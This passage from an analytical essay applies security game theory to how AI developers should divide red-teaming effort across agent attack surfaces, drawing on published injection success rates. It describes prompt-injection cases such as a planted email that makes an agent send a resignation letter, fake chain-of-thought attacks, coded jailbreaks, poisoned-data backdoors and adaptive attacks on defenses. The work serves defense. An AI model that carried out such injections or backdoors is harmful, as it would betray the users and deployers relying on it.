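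An AI developer reveals its spending in many small ways. Attackers could learn where to look from a burst of job advertisements for specialists in agent memory, or from release notes that list repeated repairs to the same tool. A developer could pool by releasing fixes for all surfaces together and describing them in equally general terms. But pooling only protects weaknesses that attackers can't find for themselves.

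### Attackers who return

Attackers of computer systems often come back, and may probe a system several times before their main attack. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) studied such repeated encounters in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*. In each period the defender chooses either a short-term defense, such as a police patrol, or a lasting one. It then tells the truth about its choice, keeps it secret or lies. The attacker hears the message and decides whether to attack, without knowing which of two types of defender it faces.

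In the first set of examples, a strong defender's patrols are twice as effective as a weak defender's, and the attacker starts out 90% sure that the defender is weak. The target is worth 20 to the attacker. After allowing for the chance of failure, attacking a patrolled target is worth about 6.7 against a weak defender and 4 against a strong one.

When an attack costs 2, it is worthwhile against either type of defender, so the attacker ignores the message and both types tell the truth. When an attack costs 8, it is worthwhile against neither, and both types still tell the truth. At a cost of 4, the strong defender keeps its choice secret and the weak one doesn't, because secrecy costs slightly more than honesty in this model and only the strong defender benefits enough to justify it. The attacker therefore takes secrecy as a sign of strength and doesn't attack in the second period. At a cost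 of 6, the weak defender imitates the strong one by keeping its choice secret a third of the time.

Defenders also lie only when costs are moderate. In another set of examples, one type of defender finds patrols expensive, so it builds a lasting defense and claims to have sent a patrol. When an attack costs 8, the lie prevents an attack in the first period. The attacker then discovers the truth, but what remains of the first defense and a new one together deter an attack in the second period. If the attacker never finds out what the defenses were, the defender can sometimes lie in both periods.

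These are numerical examples for particular values, and some of them have several equilibria. Zhuang and colleagues chose those with the highest combined payoff for both sides, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for adversaries. Still, the pattern suggests that secrecy and lies have little effect on someone who can attack an agent with an automated script, at almost no effort or expense, because that person will try regardless of what the developer claims. An attacker who needs a verified account, or weeks of work to plant poisoned data, has more reason to consider what the developer says or withholds.

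A defender can also hide how many resources it has. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) give the example of a police station that protects three districts and is equally likely to have one or two patrols on any given day. A successful attack causes a loss of 12 in either of the first two districts and 2 in the third.

When both patrols are visible, the police do best to cover each of the first two districts seven-eighths of the time and the third a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 1.5. If the second patrol is in plain clothes, an attacker sees only one patrol and can't tell whether there is another. On average, attacking one of the first two districts looks better than attacking the third, so on days with two patrols the police can cover both of those districts all the time and lose nothing. On days with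 one patrol, the loss is 6 in either case.

A small change to the payoffs reverses this result. Suppose the police gain 8 from catching someone in the third district, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They can now steer the attacker to that district by showing both patrols, for an expected gain of 0.5, compared with zero if they hide one. Guo and colleagues proved that this kind of secrecy is never worse than public commitment in their zero-sum games. Their experiments led them to conclude that public commitment starts to outperform secrecy while the payoffs are still fairly close to zero-sum.

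This is consistent with the earlier result that a zero-sum game has the same value whether or not the attacker sees the allocation. That result assumes the attacker knows the budget and how weak each surface is. Secrecy helps the defender here because the attacker doesn't know how many patrols there are. For the same reason, a developer might gain by hiding how many of an agent's actions it can check in a day.

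A defender can also give attackers partial information. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a ranger who protects two rhinos from a poacher. Each day the rhinos graze either in the two lowland pastures or in the two mountain ones, one rhino to a pasture. The ranger knows which pair they are in and can guard one pasture. The poacher gains 2 by killing a rhino, loses 1 if caught trying, loses 0.5 by going to an empty pasture, and gains or loses nothing by staying at home. The ranger loses 10 if a rhino is killed.

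Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 51% of days. If the ranger says nothing, going to the lowlands is barely worthwhile for the poacher, and the ranger's expected loss is about 2.5 a day. Now suppose that on 2% of days, always when the rhinos are in the lowlands, the ranger truthfully announces where they are. On the remaining days the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to gain nothing and can stay at home. The ranger loses an average of 5 on days with an announcement, or 0.1 a day overall.

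Rabinovich and colleagues prove that the advantage of partial disclosure over silence can be arbitrarily large. The advantage depends on the ranger having private information and on the game not being zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game the poacher can always ignore the announcements. The poacher also has to know the ranger's rule for making announcements and believe that the ranger follows it. An AI developer would find it hard to convince anonymous attackers that it follows such a precise rule.

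### Secrets that leak

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can easily change it. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, and it suggests considering how hard any secret would be to replace after a leak.

The random draw is the closest thing to a key, because the defender can draw again immediately. Changing the division of effort takes longer, and changing a trained defense may require another training run. Permission checks come close to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard. An attacker who knows that an agent needs approval to send email still can't make it send email without that approval. A model's learned resistance to injection is less likely to meet the standard, because attackers who know how a defense works can design attacks around it.

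Even a brief leak of the draw can do a lot of damage. In the running example with one team, an attacker who could see which surface was closed raised the expected loss from 3.2 to 5.6. The attacker only needs to see whether injection is closed, because a team that is closing injection can't be protecting manipulation or poisoning.

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) proves that when resources are limited, whether one target is protected must be correlated to some extent with whether others are, because protecting some targets means leaving others open. However, a defender with several resources can weaken the correlation by varying which targets it protects together. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If nothing leaks, the defender breaks even. If the attacker learns whether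 the first target has a guard, the defender loses 1.33 on average when the guards always protect the same pairs of targets, but only 0.89 with a more varied schedule that covers the first target just as often.

Leaks of the division of effort matter less. In the example with two surfaces that look alike, hidden effort on the weaker one gives a loss of 4.83, which rises to 5.66 if the attacker finds out where the effort went. A visible even split gives a loss of 5.05, so hidden effort on the weaker surface is better as long as the chance of a leak is below about 26%.

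Probing is a bigger threat to the even split because it can reveal which surface is weaker. An attacker who finds the weaker surface causes a loss of 6.73 under the even split and 5.66 if the half unit went to that surface. If more than about 36% of attackers can find the weakness for themselves, a defender who can't hide its spending should stop pooling and openly protect the weaker surface. Powell's argument therefore depends heavily on how much real attackers learn by probing.

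In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire compared how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first attacker, but it is less useful once others know about it. Secrecy therefore works best against rare attacks, and less well when attackers can try often, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they found. Attackers targeting a public AI agent can usually do all three. Poisoning training data may be an exception, because the attacker may not learn for months whether it worked.

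### Outside researchers and people who rely on the agent

Secrecy also keeps information from people who could help. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish general information, which can help either side discover new weaknesses, from information about a weakness the government already knows about.

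General information speeds up a race. *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) supposes that there are $N$ possible targets, some worth $L_1$ to the attacker and the rest a smaller amount, $L_2$. The attacker examines $k_T$ targets per period and eventually strikes the best one found. Meanwhile the defender examines $k_G$ targets per period and fully protects each one. If searching is free, an attacker who strikes after $t$ periods expects to gain

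$$\left(1-\frac{k_G\,t}{N}\right)\Big[L_1-P_0\,(L_1-L_2)\Big],$$

where $P_0$ is the chance that the attacker has not yet found a high-value target. Waiting improves the attacker's choice but gives the defender time to protect the target first.

Suppose an agent has 100 weaknesses, of which ten are worth 10 each to an attacker and the rest are worth 2 each. The developer is deciding whether to publish a detailed account of how the agent works.

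| Effect of publishing | Attackers examine per week | Defenders examine per week | Attacker's best time to strike | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 5 | 5 | Week 4 | 7.4 |
| Both sides twice as fast | 10 | 10 | Week 2 | 7.4 |
| Attackers gain more | 10 | 6 | Week 2 | 8.1 |
| Defenders gain more | 10 | 20 | Week 1 | 5.9 |

Publishing lowers the loss if it helps defenders more than attackers, even though attackers also search twice as fast, and leaves the loss unchanged if it speeds up both sides equally. Shapiro and Siegel expect governments to have this advantage over terrorists, because many independent researchers can study the information, while terrorist groups have few analysts. They compare this to the argument for open-source software, whose supporters believe that many independent users find and fix flaws faster.

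An AI developer can be less confident, because many people attack AI agents and they can use AI tools to search for weaknesses. The model also assumes that defenders immediately fix everything they find. If outside researchers found 20 weaknesses a week but the developer could fix only six, the third row would apply, and publishing would do harm.

Whether to publish a known weakness depends on how likely it is that attackers already know about it. Suppose publishing a weakness tells every attacker about it but also lets customers protect themselves, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to 20%. Publishing then reduces the expected loss if the chance that attackers already knew is above 40%. Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking how easily someone could observe the weakness. If airport swabs missed a certain explosive, terrorists would need a lot of research to find out, so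 the government should keep quiet. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals near the US Capitol, so attackers would learn less from published information about them.

A developer has little reason to conceal a weakness that people can find by chatting with the agent for an afternoon. There is more reason to conceal a gap in how the developer screens training data, because outsiders are less likely to discover it. Releasing information about one surface can also send attackers to another, so a developer can't decide about each weakness in isolation.

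A compromise is to share information only with people who can use it. Shapiro and Siegel think this works better for known weaknesses than for general information. A developer who finds a flaw in a tool knows whom to tell, but one looking for unknown flaws may not know which experts to ask. For example, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to study a US border system. They found that terrorists could evade it by degrading their own fingerprints, and that asking people with poor prints to present more fingers would counter this even if the terrorists knew about it. The program's managers had never considered that anyone might cheat this way, so they had not looked for experts on it.

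Private warnings also fail when the recipient is slow to act, as Cline's maintainers were. Shapiro and Siegel report that the US power industry became serious about stockpiling spare transformers only after many articles publicized the danger. Public disclosure could put similar pressure on a tool provider whose poor security endangers other companies' agents.

Secrecy can also deprive customers of information they need. A company that deploys an agent can't decide well which files the agent may read or which actions need approval without knowing how often attacks succeed. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials and found the same problem. One local official said that missing details hindered emergency planning but wouldn't discourage a terrorist. For most decisions about permissions, a deployer needs the attack success rate on each surface and the test conditions,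 but not the text of the successful attacks.

### Deceiving attackers

Some defenders go beyond secrecy and give attackers false information. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose this as a defense against users who disguise harmful requests to a language model, for example as a poem or a comparison of two ideas.

In their model, the attacker has one of several harmful aims and picks the disguise that the defender detects least often. If work on one disguise doesn't help with others, the defender has to spread its effort over all of them. With a total effort of $c$, $S$ possible disguises and a chance $p_{\max}$ that the attacker has the most common aim, the share of attacks that succeed is

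$$1-\frac{c}{S}\,p_{\max}.$$

Suppose there are ten disguises and four equally common aims, and the defender has two units of effort, each enough to stop one disguise for one aim. Attackers succeed 95% of the time. But if the defender can make one disguise look like the weakest, attackers will all use it. The defender can then put both units into that disguise and stop it for two of the four aims, so only half of the attacks succeed. To make the disguise look weak, the defender could appear to accept harmful requests that use it while returning useless answers.

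Wu and colleagues tested the idea on six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They counted an attack as successful if the response got past a filter and helped with the harmful aim. On the main set of harmful requests, the defense cut the success rate by 40% to 71% of its original level. However, the researchers forced the attacker to use the disguises that the model resisted best, so the experiment measured how much the defender gains if the deception works. It did not test whether attackers would fall for it. An attacker who checked whether the answers were useful might soon notice the deception.

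They did not measure the harm to honest users either. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of honest ones. About eleven of every twelve people who receive a fake answer will be honest. Someone who is openly refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but someone given a convincing, useless answer may act on it. In a medical or legal setting, that could do more harm than many of the attacks the defense prevents. Users would also have less reason to trust correct answers if they knew that the developer sometimes gave false ones on purpose.

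Decoys that honest users never see don't have this drawback. Zhuang and colleagues mention research on decoys that an attacker can't distinguish from real targets. An agent's sandbox could, for example, contain a fake password file that no legitimate task requires. An attacker who made the agent open it would waste an attempt and alert the developer.

### What developers disclose and what laws require

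AI developers already publish a good deal about how to defend agents. Meta's Rule of Two and OpenAI's guidance on limiting an agent's blast radius are public, and they give attackers little help because they rely on limits that still hold when attackers know about them. Many developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests and often include attack success rates for prompt injection. These rates give some indication of how weak a surface is, but they don't show how the developer divided its effort.

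The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run and document adversarial tests on them. Regulators can request a detailed description of the tests, but developers don't have to publish it. This form of selective release has the advantage that regulators can pressure a developer who is slow to act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Because the law focuses on catastrophes, it may not cover an attack that steals one customer's email.

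Neither law requires developers to publish how they divide red-teaming effort among an agent's surfaces. A developer would risk little by publishing this if its budget were large enough to leave attackers no more to gain from one surface than from another. A developer with a small budget and a weakness that attackers have not found would risk more.

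## The case for following the attacks instead of planning ahead

Leveling and concentrating both start from an estimate of how weak each surface is. A defender without one may do better to hold some effort back and spend it where attacks land.

Suppose the defender in the running example knows that one surface has an expected loss of 8 and the other two have 4 each, but not which is which. Splitting the four units evenly leaves a loss of 3.17 on the weakest surface, and attackers who know which one that is will cause that loss every time. If the defender instead puts one unit on each surface and keeps the fourth in reserve, the first attack hits the weakest surface and causes a loss of 4. The defender then adds the fourth unit there, leaving a loss of 2 on every surface. Compared with the even split, holding back a unit increases the loss from the first attack by 0.83 but reduces the loss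 from each later attack by 1.17, so the total loss is lower from the second attack onward.

### Letting attacks reveal the weakest link

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore analyzed this choice in an economic model of security called the iterated weakest link. A system faces several threats, and each costs the attacker a different amount to carry out. The attacker knows these costs exactly, but the defender is unsure of them. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to protect against, and the attacker uses the cheapest one still open, which shows the defender which threat that was. Once the defender closes it, the attacker moves to the next cheapest. Attacks stop when every threat still open would cost the attacker more than it would gain them.

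A defender who knew the costs could defend against the right attacks before the first one came, but an unsure defender may pay for protection against attacks no one would have tried, or suffer a breach from one it didn't protect against. Böhme and Moore found that the best strategy depends on how much the defender knows about future attacks and how much it loses by upgrading its defenses late. Waiting can therefore be rational even when effective defenses are available.

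A simplified calculation shows when waiting is better. Let $\pi$ be the chance that attackers will use a certain threat if the defender leaves it open. Closing it costs $c$ in advance or $c'$ after a breach, and the breach causes a loss of $\ell$ before the repair is finished. Waiting costs $\pi(\ell+c')$ on average, so early investment is better when

$$\pi > \frac{c}{\ell+c'}.$$

For example, suppose an agent uses five outside tools. Attackers can profit from only one of them, and the defender can't tell which. Securing a tool takes 3 units whether before or after a breach, and a breach causes a loss worth 6 units. Securing a tool early is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being the target, and each tool here has a one-in-five chance. Securing all five would take 15 units, while waiting would take 9 (6 for the breach and 3 for the repair). But if a late repair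 took 12 units, perhaps because customers had come to rely on the tool, the total for waiting would be 18 and the defender should secure all five in advance.

Red teaming before release can improve the defender's guess about the target. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work during software development. This work reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs. In the example with five tools and cheap repairs, suppose red teaming showed that one tool had a 60% chance of being the target and each of the others 10%. The defender would secure the first tool, wait on the rest and expect to pay 6.6 units instead of 9. The red teaming would be worth doing if it cost less than the 2.4 units saved.

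### How close reacting comes to the best fixed plan

Reactive defense can do nearly as well as the best fixed plan, although security experts often dismiss it as chasing the latest bug. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved this for a defender who learns from all past attacks.

In their model, a defender divides a budget $B$ over the routes into a system. Effort on a route makes attacks through it harder but never impossible. In each round, the attacker sees the division and attacks through one route, and the defender then learns which one. The defender doesn't need to know what attackers want, or even that a route exists before someone uses it.

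The defender starts with no defenses and shifts its budget gradually toward the routes that attackers use. If all routes are equally hard to defend and attackers have used route $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, its share of the budget is

$$\frac{b^{\,n_i}}{\sum_j b^{\,n_j}},$$

where the sum covers every route used so far. The number $b$ is greater than 1 and falls toward 1 as attacks accumulate, so the defender reacts less strongly to each new attack.

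"Nearly" has an exact meaning here. Suppose there are $n$ routes and each unit of effort on a route adds 1 to the cost of an attack there. After $T$ attacks, the attacker's average profit is higher than it would have been against the best fixed plan by at most

$$B\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}+\frac{\ln n+1}{T}\right).$$

With three routes and four units of effort, this limit is 0.38 after 100 attacks and 0.10 after 1,000. An even split of the budget would make each attack cost 1.33, so the gap after 100 attacks could still be more than a quarter of that cost, though it shrinks toward zero as attacks continue.

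Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for an attacker's return on investment (total gains divided by total costs). In the same example, their theorem guarantees that after about 3,300 attacks this return will be at most double what the best fixed plan would have allowed, and after about 100,000 attacks at most 10% higher. These are worst-case figures, so a defender may get this close much sooner. But the guarantee is of little use for a surface that is attacked only a few times a year.

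The fixed plan in this comparison is a demanding standard because it can be the one a defender with complete knowledge would choose. Real planners may do much worse. Suppose a system has ten equally defensible routes and only one leads to anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one must divide the budget evenly, which gives the attacker ten times the return that an informed planner would allow. A reactive defender finds the valuable route by watching where attackers go.

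The result requires a defender who can survive every attack, see which route it took and move the budget without penalty. A lab that has spent months training a model against injection can't move that work into better checks on tools. The theorems also measure what attackers gain and spend rather than what the defender loses, so an attack that earns the attacker little but ruins a customer would barely affect the result.

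Reacting only to the latest attack is a much worse strategy. If the defender in the running example moved all four units to whichever surface was hit last, an attacker could alternate between injection and manipulation. The losses would alternate between 8 and 4, averaging 6, compared with 2 under leveling. Barth and colleagues advise defenders to consider all past attacks but give exponentially less weight to older ones.

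### Fitting the budget to past attacks

Suppose that 60% of past attacks in the running example came through injection and 20% through each of the other surfaces. A defender who expects this pattern to continue should minimize the average loss,

$$0.6\,L_1+0.2\,L_2+0.2\,L_3.$$

The best allocation is about 3.06 units for injection and 0.47 for each of the others.

| Division of four units | Loss from injection | From manipulation or poisoning | Average loss if attackers stay put | Loss if they switch |
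|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past attacks (3.06, 0.47, 0.47) | 0.96 | 2.88 | 1.73 | 2.88 |
| Halfway between the two (2.53, 0.74, 0.74) | 1.39 | 2.40 | 1.79 | 2.40 |
| Leveled (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Compared with leveling, following past attacks lowers the loss by 13% if attackers keep targeting the same surfaces and raises it by 44% if they switch to the weakest one. Following past attacks has the lower expected loss as long as fewer than about 23% of attacks come from attackers who switch. A defender who is unsure of that share could choose the allocation halfway between the two, which keeps about three-quarters of the possible gain and less than half of the added risk.

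The loss of 2.88 lasts only until the defender adjusts. Suppose the defender has seen 100 attacks, and from then on every attacker goes to the weaker of manipulation and poisoning. A defender who refits the allocation after each attack will return to the leveled plan after 80 more attacks. The average loss over those 80 is about 2.34. Giving less weight to older attacks would shorten the adjustment but make the allocation more sensitive to chance.

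Attackers could also create a misleading pattern on purpose. If they made enough low-effort injection attempts, with no chance of success, to raise injection's share of recorded attacks to 90% and leave 5% on each of the other two surfaces, the fitted allocation would put all four units on injection. They could then cause a loss of 4 through either of the other surfaces. Counting only serious attempts would help, though defenders may find it hard to tell them from decoys.

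### How developers learn from attacks

A developer can stage attacks itself instead of waiting for real attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, try them on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attacks. In one case, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation.

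OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks this model finds, and uses those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It can also add techniques that it sees real attackers use. The December 2025 post gives no response times or success rates, but its successor, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that an early version of a new automated attacker discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target model's private reasoning. These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

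Staged attacks reveal weaknesses without harming customers, but they show less about which surfaces real attackers will target. GPT-Red trained on scenarios in which it controlled, for example, part of a file, a web page banner or an email. OpenAI can't learn from GPT-Red's success there whether criminals will prefer to poison training data.

Other methods generalize from a few observed attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied six strategies for jailbreaking a model, or getting it to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They took one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations, and trained a filter on the results.

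The filter cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. For example, one strategy hid requests in a simple letter-substitution code or in numbers, and its unseen variant used Morse code. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set. The models in this experiment are now old, and the method depends on someone first noticing a successful jailbreak.

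A defense can also learn without retraining. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with an empty memory. A model reviews each finished task, and if the agent did something harmful, the system writes a rule for avoiding it and shows the agent that rule in similar tasks later. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 0.42%. When there was no attack, the agent completed as many tasks as before.

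This approach lets the first few attacks through. In one run with 100 harmful requests, an attacker that kept revising its prompts succeeded on 98 against an undefended model and on 10 against the learning system. The earliest requests succeeded while the system's memory was still empty.

In another test, Le and colleagues stopped the system from learning after 100 requests. Attackers succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense, 13.4% with the rules frozen at that point and 9.4% when the system kept learning. Most of the improvement came from rules the system had by then, which suggests that developers should supply some rules in advance. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects new jailbreaks from the internet and research papers, so a developer can learn from attacks on other people's systems.

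Published response times are rare, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. When the filter misses a new kind of harmful message, an automated system writes training data and produces a new version. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's staff. In two months of 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

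Faster repair strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose each hour of an unrepaired breach causes a loss worth 0.1 units of effort, and securing a surface takes 3 units whether it is done before or after an attack. If repair takes 90 hours, securing the surface early is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 25%. That threshold rises to 43% if repair takes 40 hours, 56% if it takes 24, and 65% if it takes 16.

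These figures are measured from the start of the attack, though, while Sangfor's are measured from when its staff take up a suspected threat. The system also needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it can write training data, so a slow or cautious attacker could do a lot of damage before supplying that many.

Developers can also pay outsiders to attack first. OpenAI's safety bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, and SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems. In November 2026, the company raised the top reward in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes and others to better-trained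 classifiers.

A bounty's rules affect which weaknesses the developer learns about. OpenAI requires a reported injection to work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check but excludes less reliable attacks, and an attack that works only 10% of the time still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The number of reports on each surface partly reflects what the developer pays for and what researchers find easy to test, so it is a poor guide to how real attackers divide their efforts.

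### Breaches that come too late or stay hidden

Following the attacks works well on a surface where they are frequent and visible and each does little damage. Many prompt injections against a public browsing agent may fit, since each affects one user and the developer can study the text afterward. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful output can do great damage. If an agent can transfer a company's funds or delete its backups, the first successful attack may do serious damage before the defender can respond.

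The earlier rule for a single threat reflects this. If a breach would cause a loss of 300 and a late repair would take 30 units, then 3 units of effective early work are worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.9%. Even this calculation understates the case for early work when a company couldn't survive the loss, because it relies on results averaging out over time, and a company that has failed can't recover its loss later.

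Hidden attacks cause a different problem, because the defender wrongly concludes that they are rare. Suppose attacks in the running example fall evenly on the three surfaces, but the defender notices only one poisoning attack in ten. If it fitted its allocation to the attacks it noticed, it would give 2.5 units to injection, 1.5 to manipulation and nothing to poisoning. The average loss from the noticed attacks would be 1.54, but the true average would be 2.28, compared with 2 under leveling.

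Automated defenses can have the same blind spot. Ming and colleagues compared Sangfor's system with AdaptiveGuard, a rival method that retrains a filter when messages look unusual. Two kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged them and the filter never learned to block them. Sangfor's system also looks for messages whose meaning is far from anything in its training data, but people still have to confirm that those messages are harmful.

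A backdoor is even harder to learn from. It is a hidden behavior, planted through poisoned training data, that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The attacker may plant it months before the model's release and use it once. Until then the developer has no breach to study, and a bounty hunter who doesn't know the trigger may never find it. By the time the developer records the attack, the harm may be done, and removing the backdoor may require retraining the model. The developer therefore has to fund checks on training data in advance, even if it has never seen an attack there.

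## How vulnerable each surface is, and whether the figures can be compared

The running example used assumed figures for how often attacks on each surface succeed and how much damage they do. AI developers now publish detailed success rates for prompt injection, but little on manipulation, less on poisoning and almost nothing on damage.

### Injection through code, screens and browsers

Injection covers several surfaces, since an agent can encounter a planted instruction in a code repository, on the screen of a computer it is operating, or in a web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives separate results for these surfaces.

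For coding and computer use, the attacks came from Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan also ran a stronger version of Shade on the coding scenarios. For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional red teamers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario.

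Each test ran with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer tests, the safeguards were "probes", which check a tool's output for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
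| Coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Coding looks like the most vulnerable surface by far, but the weakness may not be in Fable 5.1 itself. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks that reached it succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

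Retraining Fable 5.1 would therefore do little to lower the coding figure, while changing which requests go to Opus 4.8 might cut it sharply. But even with zero successes in 369 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%. Shade had also practiced on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have suited the older model better.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use for dividing effort because they are averages over its test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in content succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, three versions of the same model. The hidden instructions can arrive through emails, web pages, files, code or tools, and a team couldn't tell from an average which of these to work on.

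A new attack route can also appear between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that its resistance got worse for text that users paste in. If someone pastes a suspicious email into the chat and asks for a summary, the attacker's words become part of the user's own message, which probes that check only tool outputs would miss.

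### One attempt or two hundred

An attack success rate usually means the share of attempts that succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. Just over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, yet nearly all the agents carried out most of the forbidden behaviors within 10 to 100 attempts.

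How fast the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on the surface. The technology news site VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in early 2026. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%.

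A developer can't work out the later figures from the first one. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The lower reported rates suggest that some scenarios resist attack almost regardless of the number of attempts, while others fail after only a few.

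The number of attempts an attacker gets can change which surface is weakest. Suppose each attempt on one surface has an independent 2% chance of success, while on a second surface any attack succeeds in one scenario in ten and no attack succeeds in the rest. A single attempt is five times as likely to succeed on the second surface. By the sixth attempt, however, an attacker is more likely to have succeeded on the first, and after 100 attempts the chance is 87% on the first and still 10% on the second.

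Counting scenarios instead of attempts doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may get more attempts per scenario on one surface than on another. In the table for Fable 5.1, they breached 14% of the computer-use scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and 9% of the browsing ones with only ten at each. The computer-use attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. If those successes were equally likely to come at any point, ten attempts per scenario would have breached less than 1% of the computer-use scenarios on average.

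The right figure for a defender depends on whether attackers can practice first. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it. An attacker with an account on the same service could first test 200 versions in private, where failures are harmless and may go unnoticed, and then send the one that worked. For a public agent, the many-attempt figure therefore seems the better guide to how vulnerable it is to injection.

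The single-attempt figure suits surfaces where each attempt is slow or easy to notice, such as planting training data or talking to a bank's assistant from a verified account. Anthropic considers 200 attempts generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know exactly which system they face and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly.

### Attacks chosen in advance and attacks fitted to the defense

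A defense can also do well in testing because the attacks weren't adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defenses against injection and jailbreaks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, though most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

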